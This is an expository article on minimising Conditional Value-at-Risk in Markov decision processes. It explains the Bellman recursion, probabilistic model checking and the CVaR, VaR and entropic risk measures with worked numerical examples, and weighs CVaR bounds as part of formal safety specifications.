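# Optimising Conditional Value-at-Risk in dynamic programming, and its use in formal safety specifications

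## Planning by expected cost, and requirements that can be checked

Dynamic programming plans a sequence of decisions under uncertainty by working backwards from the last decision to the first. In its usual form, it finds the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Minimising this average can be the wrong goal for safety, because a plan with a low average cost may still end in disaster one time in a hundred. A common alternative is to minimise Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, but the usual form of dynamic programming does not do this. Both the reasons for this and what it means for a computer to check a safety requirement are much easier to understand once the expected-cost case is clear.

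### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system that a controller can influence but not fully predict. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states. The controller picks one of the actions available in that state, the system moves at random to a next state, and the move has a cost. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. This is called the Markov property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. The randomness represents what the designer cannot foresee, such as people in the way or a noisy sensor.

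In symbols, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $c(s,a,s')$ is the cost of that move. A run of $T$ steps passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ with actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, and its total cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Here larger numbers are always worse.

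A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history of the run and may be randomised. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken so far. Once the policy is fixed, $C$ is a random variable. Planning means finding the policy that gives $C$ the best distribution, which requires scoring each distribution by a single number. The expectation $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the standard score.

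Trying every policy is infeasible even for small systems. With 10 states, 2 actions in each state and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) deterministic Markov policies, and far more deterministic policies that depend on the history.

### The Bellman recursion

Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come when the system is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. At the end nothing remains to pay, so $V_T(s) = 0$. For earlier steps,

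$$V_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,c(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\big].$$

This is the Bellman recursion. For each action, it adds the cost of the next move to the best value of the state where that move ends, and averages this sum over the possible next states. It then takes the smallest average across the actions. The toy system above needs 200 such averages.

The recursion rests on two facts about expectations. One is the tower property: the expectation of the total is the expectation of the conditional expectations,

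$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid s_1]\,\big].$$

A school's average mark is the average of its class averages, weighted by class size. Expected cost can be calculated in the same way, so a planner can replace everything that can happen after state $s_1$ with one number, the expected remaining cost. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this property makes a value function for each time step possible, and that most risk measures applied to the total cost, including CVaR, lack it.

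The other fact is monotonicity. If one random cost is no larger than another in every outcome, its expectation is no larger either. Improving the continuation from any one state therefore never makes the whole plan worse, so the planner can choose the best continuation from each state separately and never has to revisit the choice. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, treat monotonicity as the minimum requirement for any objective over several stages. They connect it with Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at the later stages.

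The two facts together also show why a Markov policy is enough. No policy, even one that uses the full history, can have an expected remaining cost below $V_t$ at any step $t$. The proof is by backward induction, starting at the end, where both are zero. For a history that ends in state $s$ at step $t$, the expected remaining cost is, by the tower property, an average over actions and next states of the cost of the move plus the expected cost after it. If the bound holds at step $t+1$, then by monotonicity, replacing that later cost with $V_{t+1}$ cannot raise the average. The result is an average over actions of the quantities that the recursion compares, so it is at least the smallest of them, which is $V_t(s)$. A policy that always takes the minimising action attains this bound, and that action depends only on $s$ and $t$. The short overview of MDPs in *Structure Theorems for Real-Time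 Variable-Rate Coding With and Without Side Information* (2011) proves the result by the same kind of induction, in which the expression to be minimised depends on the history only through its last state.

A planner who minimises expected cost in a Markov system can ignore past costs because they add the same constant to every option still open, so they do not change which option has the lowest expected cost. The Markov property alone is not enough to make the past irrelevant. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies decision makers whose attitude to risk shifts with what they have already consumed or grown used to. For them, the relevant state may be the entire history, even when the physical system is Markov.

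Many problems have no fixed number of steps and run until the system reaches a goal. The planner then uses value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the same update until the values settle. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) states the standard conditions for convergence, chiefly that some policy reaches the goal with certainty and that every policy that doesn't has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Under these conditions, the best action depends only on the state, not on the time step.

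### A two-step example

A small system illustrates most of what follows. With probability 1/2 it enters a state called Bad, which costs 100 and offers no choice. Otherwise it enters a state called Choice, which costs nothing and gives the controller two actions. Gamble costs 80 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. Safe always costs 60.

The recursion starts at the end. In Choice, Gamble has expected cost $0.4 \times 80 = 32$ and Safe has expected cost 60, so the best value of Choice is 32. At the start, the expected total is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 32 = 66$. If the controller chose Safe instead, the expected total would be $50 + 30 = 80$.

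| Total cost | Probability with Gamble | Probability with Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected total | 66 | 80 |

The cost of Bad does not affect the decision in Choice. If Bad cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expected total would rise to 516, but Gamble would still be the right action because its expected cost is 32 and the alternative's is 60. Deciding Choice separately from the other branch keeps the computation small, but it also means that the controller weighs a loss of 80 only by its probability. Meggendorfer objects that minimising expected cost means accepting any amount of risk in return for a slightly better average.

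### Specifications and model checkers

An objective ranks policies, whereas a safety specification is a precise requirement on how the system behaves, which is either true or false of a given model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combine a specification with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to that model. They aim to extend this approach to advanced AI, where they argue that testing alone cannot give a quantitative guarantee because testers may miss a serious failure. Engineers already routinely write such specifications for narrower systems, such as robots that must avoid collisions and controllers that must keep a machine within a safe region.

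When the world model is an MDP, the verifier is usually a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes whether the model satisfies a requirement written in a formal logic. PRISM and Storm are widely used examples. Most quantitative requirements bound either the probability of an event, most simply that of ever reaching a failure state, or an expected cost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example of each for their robot, requiring that it reach its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8, and that the expected number of times it enters a hazardous square in the first 20 steps be at most 1.5.

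Both requirements leave open which policies must meet them. Verification, in the strict sense, means checking whether the bound holds under every policy, which suits a system whose choices are unknown or hostile. Synthesis means finding one policy under which the bound holds. Suppose the two-step system must have an expected cost of at most 70. Verification fails because Safe has an expected cost of 80, while synthesis succeeds and returns Gamble.

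The probability of failure is an expected value, the average over runs when each run that reaches a failure state scores 1 and every other run scores 0. The Bellman recursion can therefore compute both expected costs and failure probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that in both cases a policy that depends only on the current state and does not randomise is sufficient. If a lost gamble in the two-step system ends in a state called Loss, and both Bad and Loss count as failures, the probability of failure is 0.7 with Gamble and 0.5 with Safe. A limit of 0.6 on that probability therefore rules out Gamble, which the cost limit of 70 requires.

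Combining requirements can make a randomised policy necessary. If the limits are 0.65 for failure and 70 for expected cost, neither action alone satisfies both, but a controller that takes Gamble with probability 0.75 does, with a failure probability of 0.65 and an expected cost of 69.5. A requirement can also make the policy need memory. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) mention queries for the probability of reaching a target before the accumulated cost passes some limit. The right action may then depend on how much of the limit the run has already used.

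The same tutorial applies the whole procedure to a children's board game. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and the players must pick all sixteen before a raven reaches the orchard. A six-sided die shows one of the four fruits, a basket that lets the player pick any fruit, or the raven, which then moves a step closer. The only decision is which fruit to take when the basket comes up. Storm builds an MDP of about 22,500 states from a description of these rules, solves the Bellman equations and returns 0.6314 as the highest achievable probability of winning. It can also return a policy that achieves this, which amounts to picking from the fullest tree. A second query gives an average game length of between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose.

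These answers come from software, which can be wrong. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision setting from one in a million to 0.1, the winning probability came out as 0.5815. That loss of accuracy was deliberate, but Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four unintended sources of error in model checkers: programming bugs, algorithms that are unsound in some cases, rounding errors, and faults in outside libraries. They propose that the checker output a certificate that a much simpler program can verify. To certify an upper bound on the probability of failure, the checker outputs a number for each state, and the simpler program applies one Bellman update, taking the worst action in each state. If no number increases, monotonicity guarantees that the probability of failure cannot exceed those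 numbers under any policy. In the two-step system, a certificate could assign 1 to Bad and Loss, 0.4 to Choice, 0.7 to the start and 0 to the harmless endings. The update gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$ at the start and changes nothing elsewhere, so 0.7 is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure from there.

### What the guarantee is relative to

A certificate of this kind shows that the calculation is correct, but not that the modeller's transition probabilities are. Volk and colleagues show how much the result can depend on those probabilities by letting the probability of each face of the die lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best winning probability is then 0.7961 if the probabilities within those limits are set in the players' favour and 0.4315 if they are set against them. They observe that a shift of 1/36 matters much more in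 this game than how well the players choose.

The two-step system behaves in a similar way. Gamble has the lower expected cost until the chance of losing it reaches 0.75, so it remains the right choice even if the true chance is well above the assumed 0.4. But the bound of 70 on expected cost fails as soon as that chance exceeds 0.5, so a model can be accurate enough to choose a policy but too inaccurate to guarantee that the policy meets the bound.

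Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least makes them visible. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. It is a good reason to write the model down, but the model may still be wrong. They also suggest a way to discount for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proven to meet its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37. Keeping it above 0.99 for the same number of steps would require $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.00001.

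## What CVaR measures

CVaR averages the cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is called the tail fraction and might be 0.4 or 0.01, for example. The definitions below apply to any random cost $C$, whether or not it comes from an MDP. The only part that needs care is where the worst fraction begins.

### The boundary of the tail

Value-at-Risk (VaR) marks that boundary. It is the smallest cost level that $C$ exceeds with probability at most α:

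$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{\,v : \Pr[C > v] \le \alpha\,\}.$$

Meggendorfer gives the example of a cost that is 2, 5, 7, 8 or 9, with probabilities 20%, 35%, 25%, 5% and 15%. For α = 0.4, the VaR is 7, because 7 is the lowest of these costs that is exceeded with probability at most 40%. The cost exceeds 5 with probability 45% and exceeds 7 with probability 20%.

It is tempting to define CVaR as the average of the costs beyond the VaR, but here that average does not cover the right share of outcomes. Costs above 7 have a combined probability of 20%, and costs of 7 or more have 45%. Neither is 40%, because the cost of 7 straddles the boundary. The correct definition counts only as much of it as the tail still has room for. With $v = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$,

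$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\Pr[C>v]\;\mathbb{E}[C \mid C>v] + \big(\alpha - \Pr[C>v]\big)\,v\Big).$$

In the example, the tail consists of all of the 9s (15%), all of the 8s (5%) and 20 of the 25 percentage points at 7. This gives

$$\frac{0.15\times 9 + 0.05\times 8 + 0.20\times 7}{0.4} = \frac{3.15}{0.4} = 7.875.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this step as splitting an atom of probability. They show that the true value lies between two simpler averages, one over the costs strictly above the VaR and one over the costs at or above it. Here those averages are 8.75 and about 7.78. Both equal the true value when the cost distribution is continuous, but a finite MDP with a fixed number of steps has finitely many possible total costs, so splitting the atom is routinely necessary.

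A third shortcut sums the probability-weighted costs at or above the VaR and divides by α. This is also correct only for continuous distributions. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives an example in which the shortcut's result moves in the wrong direction as the tail fraction changes. With the costs given above and α = 0.25, the shortcut returns 14, although no outcome costs more than 9.

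CVaR is also called "average value-at-risk" and "expected shortfall". In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) prove that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity. They argue that the word "conditional" is misleading because, in general, no event defined by the cost alone has CVaR as its conditional average. They also justify the corrected definition by showing that the average of the worst fraction α of independently sampled costs converges to CVaR as the number of samples grows.

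The tail fraction sets how cautious the score is. For the same five costs:

| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7.875 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 8.75 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the expected cost, 5.65. As α shrinks, CVaR rises towards the worst-case cost, which is 9 in this example. That cost has probability 15%, so CVaR equals 9 for every α up to 0.15. When the worst outcome is this common, CVaR at 1% is the same as the worst-case cost.

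CVaR changes continuously with α, whereas VaR jumps. At α = 0.45, VaR drops from 7 to 5, while CVaR is 7.78 with no jump. Some authors define VaR to be 7 at that point, and Meggendorfer notes that the choice does not affect CVaR. The convention for stating the level is more troublesome. Rockafellar and Uryasev, like much of the finance literature, state the confidence level $1-\alpha$, so their 95% CVaR is the average of the worst 5%.

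### The threshold formula

The definition requires the VaR first, and the VaR changes with every policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this for continuous distributions, and their 2002 paper extends it to all distributions with a finite mean. Write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{\, z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

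One can think of $z$ as a reserve set aside in advance, with a penalty of $1/\alpha$ for each unit of cost beyond it. With α = 0.4 the penalty is 2.5 per unit. In the running example:

- With a reserve of 5, the expected overrun is $0.25\times2 + 0.05\times3 + 0.15\times4 = 1.25$, and the formula gives $5 + 1.25/0.4 = 8.125$.
- With a reserve of 7, the expected overrun is $0.05\times1 + 0.15\times2 = 0.35$, and the formula gives $7 + 0.35/0.4 = 7.875$.
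- With a reserve of 8, the expected overrun is 0.15, and the formula gives 8.375.

The total is smallest at a reserve of 7, the VaR, where it equals the CVaR computed above. Raising the reserve $z$ by a small amount adds that amount to the total and reduces the expected penalty by $\Pr[C>z]/\alpha$ times as much. The total therefore falls as long as $\Pr[C>z]>\alpha$, and stops falling at the VaR. If α is exactly 0.45, any reserve between 5 and 7 gives the same minimum, which is why the disputed convention for VaR makes no difference to CVaR.

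The formula turns minimising CVaR into two minimisations, one over policies and one over $z$, which can be done in either order. For a fixed $z$, the planner minimises the expectation of a function of the total cost. Dynamic programming can do this exactly if the state also records $z$ minus the cost accumulated so far.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also use the formula to explain why VaR is much harder to optimise than CVaR. CVaR is the minimum value of the expression, and VaR is the point where that minimum occurs. A slight change in the data changes the minimum value only slightly, but if the curve is nearly flat around its minimum, the point where the minimum occurs can jump from one end of the flat stretch to the other.

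### The reweighting formula

CVaR is also the answer to a question about pessimism. Suppose that outcome $i$ has cost $c_i$ and probability $q_i$, and that an adversary may change the probabilities but may not multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. The highest expected cost that the adversary can produce is the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\Big\{ \sum_i \xi_i c_i \;:\; \sum_i \xi_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{q_i}{\alpha} \Big\}.$$

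Hau and colleagues give this formula alongside the threshold formula, in the version for rewards, where the maximum becomes a minimum.

The adversary maximises the expected cost by raising the probability of the highest-cost outcome to its limit, then doing the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0.4, each probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.5. The 9s go from 0.15 to 0.375 and the 8s from 0.05 to 0.125. As in the definition, the 7s make up the remainder, which here is 0.5, below their limit of 0.625. The lower-cost outcomes get probability zero, and the expected cost is $3.375 + 1 + 3.5 = 7.875$.

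In a sequential problem, the adversary can do this reweighting one branching point at a time. Methods that split the tail fraction across successor states are based on this property.

### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and co-authors proposed a short list of properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. For a measure ρ of random costs, the axioms are:

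- Monotonicity: if $C$ is never larger than $D$, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(D)$.
- Translation: adding a certain cost $k$ raises the risk by exactly $k$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(C + D) \le \rho(C) + \rho(D)$.

The last axiom expresses the idea that combining two risks should not create risk that neither had alone. It also lets an engineer bound the risk of two subsystems separately and add the bounds to get a valid bound for the whole.

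VaR fails this test. Suppose two independent components each have a 4% chance of failing, a failure costs 100, and α is 0.05. Each component alone has a VaR of 0, because the chance of any cost is below 5%. But the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.84%, so the VaR of the combined cost is 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to 0.

Each component has a CVaR of $0.04 \times 100/0.05 = 80$, and the two sum to 160. Both components fail with probability 0.16%, so the worst 5% of outcomes for the pair consists of this 0.16% and another 4.84% in which only one fails. The pair's CVaR is $(0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100)/0.05 = 103.2$, which is less than 160.

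Point masses keep the example simple, but the failure also occurs with continuous distributions. In separate work, Tasche constructs two independent, continuously distributed losses that each have a 99% VaR of 98. Their sum has a 99% VaR of about 203.2, which exceeds the 196 obtained by adding the two VaRs. He adds that critics object to this property of VaR because it can reward splitting up a large firm.

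CVaR satisfies all four axioms. Subadditivity follows from the reweighting formula because an adversary who must use one set of weights for the sum of two costs cannot raise the total expected cost above what it could reach by choosing separate weights for each.

This result depends on the boundary correction. Acerbi and Tasche warn that the plain average of costs at or above the VaR, which some authors called coherent, is not coherent in general. The two components are a counterexample. Each has a VaR of 0, so its plain average covers every outcome and comes to 4. The pair has a VaR of 100, and the average of the costs at or above that is about 102, far more than 4 + 4.

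### Variance, the worst case and VaR

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the oldest of the alternatives. It penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as much as bad ones, and Meggendorfer objects that minimising it may even lead a controller to perform badly on purpose when things go unexpectedly well. For example, if a task costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, a controller that wastes 10 whenever the task would have cost 0 reduces the variance from 25 to 0, but makes half the outcomes worse and improves none.

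Variance is easy to work with, and sometimes it is enough. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that choosing the investment portfolio with the lowest variance is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. They also prove that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed, the constraint on average return is binding and α is at most 0.5. This is because VaR and CVaR of a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ both equal μ plus a fixed multiple of σ. At α = 0.05, the multiples are about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for CVaR. Losses from rare, severe failures are not normally distributed, so this equivalence is little help for most safety problems.

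Křetínský and Meggendorfer treat worst-case analysis as central to verification. It is the right choice when the probabilities of the environment's behaviour are unknown, because it needs only a list of what is possible. Where probabilities are available, ignoring them can make the result useless. The grid robot, whose move east succeeds with probability 0.6, is certain to succeed eventually if it keeps trying. But a run in which every attempt fails is conceivable, so the worst-case number of attempts is infinite, while the CVaR at α = 0.01 is about 6.7 attempts.

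VaR has the opposite defect, because it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the boundary are. If the highest cost in Meggendorfer's distribution were 9,000 instead of 9, the VaR at α = 0.4 would still be 7, while the CVaR would rise from 7.875 to 3,379.5. Křetínský and Meggendorfer repeat an older verdict that VaR is "seductive, but dangerous". This insensitivity is also the best reason to use VaR, because a modeller who knows roughly how often things go wrong, but not how severe the rarest failures are, can still calculate it. VaR also translates directly into a statement about probability, since it is at most $v$ exactly when the cost exceeds $v$ with probability at most α.

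### Entropic measures and the simple recursion

Entropic measures reach the tail by a different route. They weight every outcome, but the weight grows exponentially with the cost. For a chosen risk aversion β > 0, the entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

Economists speak of exponential utility when a decision maker ranks options in this way. Its great advantage is that it keeps a recursion as simple as Bellman's. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the cost of the next move separates from everything after it. Let $W_t(s)$ be the lowest expected value of $e^{\beta \times \text{remaining cost}}$ from state $s$ at step $t$, with $W_T(s) = 1$. Then

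$$W_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta c(s,a,s')}\, W_{t+1}(s').$$

Costs already incurred multiply every remaining option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best. In the two-step system with Gamble and Safe, a planner with β = 0.01 assigns Gamble a risk of about 39.9 and prefers it to Safe, which has a certain cost of 60. With β = 0.05, Gamble's risk is about 62.2, so the planner prefers Safe. The cost of Bad does not affect either choice, just as it did not for expected cost.

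The disadvantage is that β is hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on the units of cost. The measure is also not coherent. At β = 0.05, doubling all the costs of Gamble more than doubles its risk, from 62.2 to about 141.7. This violates homogeneity, and it also violates subadditivity, because doubling a cost is the same as adding it to itself.

Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR) restores coherence and brings back the tail fraction. Converted to costs, the definition in Hau and colleagues is

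$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{\beta>0} \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]}{\alpha}.$$

Like CVaR, EVaR ranges from the expected cost at α = 1 to the worst case as α approaches 0. Its reweighting formula limits the total distortion of the probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to $\log(1/\alpha)$, whereas CVaR caps each probability separately. Every reweighting that CVaR permits stays within this limit, so EVaR is never below CVaR. For Meggendorfer's costs at α = 0.4, EVaR is about 8.34 and CVaR is 7.875. A planner can minimise EVaR by running the exponential recursion for each value of β and keeping the best result, without tracking past costs within a run.

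CVaR is easier to explain than either entropic measure because it is the average of the worst outcomes, but it lacks their recursion. In the threshold formula, the cost accumulated so far sits inside $(C-z)_+$ and does not factor out. A run whose accumulated cost is well below $z$ can incur some further cost without penalty, while a run that has already reached $z$ incurs a penalty of $1/\alpha$ for every additional unit. The best action can therefore differ between two runs that have reached the same state at the same step.

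## What a CVaR bound adds to a safety specification

A CVaR requirement sets a limit $c$ on the CVaR of the total cost at a chosen tail fraction α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le c.$$

A CVaR bound usually takes more work to verify than a limit on failure probability, expected cost or worst-case cost. The case for the extra work is that each simpler limit mishandles rare, severe failures.

### The argument from severity

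Some failures do far more harm than others. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the example of surgical software that looks for the shortest path to an organ. A path that is slightly too long is a minor error, while one that runs too close to an artery or a nerve can endanger the patient.

Suppose two controllers do the same job. A successful run costs 1, and both controllers fail in 1% of runs. Controller A's failures always cost 10. One in ten of controller B's failures costs 1,000, and the others cost 10.

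| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cost 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of cost 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Probability of cost 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VaR at α = 0.005 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 1.09 | 2.08 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 10 | 109 |
| Worst-case cost | 10 | 1,000 |

A limit on the probability of failure does not distinguish between the two controllers, because it depends only on how often they fail, not on how severe the failures are. A limit on VaR at α = 0.005 does not distinguish between them either, since the cost of 1,000 lies beyond the VaR threshold. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) gives this as a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR and to chance constraints, which limit the probability of breaking a safety rule.

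Expected cost accounts for severity, but it averages rare failures with uneventful runs. Controller B has the same expected cost as a controller that costs 2.08 every time and never fails, so any limit on expected cost low enough to reject B also rejects this harmless alternative. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach* (2019) similarly argues that methods that compute the probability of staying safe do not explicitly account for rare events with serious consequences, because they evaluate costs as expectations.

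A limit on the worst-case cost would reject B and accept A, but only because the model of A is so simple. If a more detailed model gave A a one-in-a-billion chance of costing 1,000, both controllers would have the same worst case, and both would exceed a limit of, say, 20. According to the 2019 paper, methods built on an adversarial environment assume that harmful events always occur, which can make their solutions of little practical use. The paper addresses systems where mild violations of a constraint are inevitable and extreme ones are unacceptable.

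At α = 0.01, a CVaR limit of 20 rules out B but allows A and the harmless controller whose cost is always 2.08. The one-in-a-billion disaster would raise A's CVaR only from 10 to 10.0001.

CVaR weighs extra cost inside the tail $1/\alpha$ times as heavily as an expectation does, which is 100 times as heavily at $\alpha = 0.01$. For example, A becomes B if the cost of 0.1% of runs rises from 10 to 1,000. This adds $0.001 \times 990 = 0.99$ to the expected cost, but $0.99/0.01 = 99$ to the CVaR, because CVaR divides the same amount by α.

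### What the bound guarantees

A CVaR limit also implies limits on probability, which are easier to explain to someone who has to approve the system. CVaR averages costs that are all at least as high as the VaR, so the VaR cannot exceed it. If the CVaR is at most $c$, the VaR is too, and therefore

$$\Pr[C > c] \le \alpha.$$

With a limit of 20 at α = 0.01, the cost exceeds 20 in at most 1% of runs.

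If costs are never negative, there is a stronger result for severe failures. Take any cost level $k$ above $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that the cost reaches it. By the inequality above, $p$ is at most α, so all of these outcomes lie in the worst fraction α. They contribute at least $pk/\alpha$ to the tail average, and the other outcomes in the tail contribute at least zero. Since the whole average is at most $c$,

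$$\Pr[C \ge k] \le \frac{\alpha c}{k} \quad \text{for every } k > c.$$

The limit of 20 therefore allows a cost of 1,000 or more with probability at most 0.0002. Controller B exceeds this probability by a factor of five. The CVaR limit alone gives no tighter bound, because a system that costs $k$ with probability $\alpha c/k$ and otherwise costs nothing has a CVaR of exactly $c$.

One CVaR limit thus implies a schedule of probability limits, in which the limit for a failure ten times as severe is one tenth as high. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar schedule, a "societal risk curve", which states how often per year society will accept adverse events of each magnitude. Instead of using CVaR, a specification could list a probability limit for each level of severity, and an ordinary model checker could verify the limits one by one.

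Such a list is not equivalent to the CVaR limit. Consider a system that costs 1,000 with probability 0.0002, 100 with probability 0.0018, 20 with probability 0.008 and otherwise 1. It meets every probability limit that follows from a CVaR of 20, but its own CVaR is

$$\frac{0.0002\times1000 + 0.0018\times100 + 0.008\times20}{0.01} = 54.$$

Separate limits for each level of severity let a system use its full allowance at every level at once, whereas a CVaR limit makes all the levels share one allowance. But separate limits can be stricter about disasters. If the public wants failures that are ten times as bad to be a hundred times as rare, separate limits can require this directly, which a single CVaR limit cannot do.

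Two controllers can each meet a CVaR limit but break it when an operator chooses between them at random. Suppose the limit is 20. A controller that always costs 20 has a CVaR of 20, and so does one that costs 1,000 with probability 0.0002 and otherwise nothing. If the operator tosses a coin to choose between them, the CVaR is 29.8. Limits on probability and expected cost always still hold under such a random choice. Křetínský and Meggendorfer list CVaR's non-linearity in random combinations of strategies among the surprises that kept them from simply adapting existing methods.

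### When a simpler requirement is enough

Many specifications only distinguish success from failure. A robot either enters the forbidden area or it does not. If failure costs 1, success costs 0 and the probability of failure is $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

If $p$ is less than α, the tail contains all the failures and some successes; otherwise it contains only failures. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0.5 at α = 0.01 is therefore equivalent to requiring a failure probability of at most 0.005. CVaR adds nothing to a probability bound here, and it even loses information, because it has the same value for a failure probability of 1% as for one of 50%.

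When outcomes do differ in severity, an expected-cost requirement may still be enough. Setting $z = 0$ in the threshold formula shows that for non-negative costs

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

Any system with an expected cost of at most $\alpha c$ therefore has a CVaR of at most $c$, so a standard model checker can guarantee a CVaR limit by bounding the expected cost. However, this bound can be too strict. For a CVaR limit of 20 at α = 0.01, the expected cost would have to be at most 0.2, and the job costs 1 even when nothing goes wrong. No controller can meet that requirement, although A easily meets the CVaR limit.

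The designer can respond by leaving out the routine cost and counting only the part of the cost above 1. The expected excess is then 0.09 for A and 1.08 for B. By the threshold formula with $z = 1$, CVaR is at most 20 whenever the expected excess is at most $0.01 \times (20-1) = 0.19$. Controller A meets this limit and B does not, so an ordinary expected-cost requirement separates them just as well as CVaR did.

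This solution works because the routine cost is known and is the same in every run. If uneventful runs instead cost anything from 1 to 15, depending on the weather, and the controller's choices affect this range, the designer has no obvious place to draw the line between routine cost and harm. With any fixed threshold, a system that passes the test still meets the CVaR limit, but a poor threshold may reject other systems that also meet it. The CVaR requirement avoids this problem because a policy satisfies it if at least one threshold works, and the best threshold may differ from one policy to another.

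The severity argument is therefore weaker than it first seems. A designer who can record harm separately from operating costs should try limiting expected harm first. CVaR is most useful when ordinary runs vary widely and the same scale measures both inconvenience and disaster.

### Events much rarer than the tail fraction

CVaR averages the costs within the tail, so it is risk-neutral there. Controller B has the same CVaR at α = 0.01 as a controller that costs 109 in 1% of runs and 1 in the rest. This CVaR therefore doesn't reflect the view that a small chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a larger chance of losing 109.

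CVaR dilutes the cost of events much rarer than α, the same problem that made expected cost unsuitable. Suppose that one in a million of controller A's runs costs 100,000 instead of 10. This failure is ten thousand times as costly as A's usual one, but the CVaR at α = 0.01 rises only to 19.999, which still meets the limit of 20. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* presents its method as a step towards AI systems that account better for rare but high-impact failures. The choice of α determines how rare such failures can be before CVaR largely fails to reflect them.

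| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of A with the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 2.08 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 109 | 19.999 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

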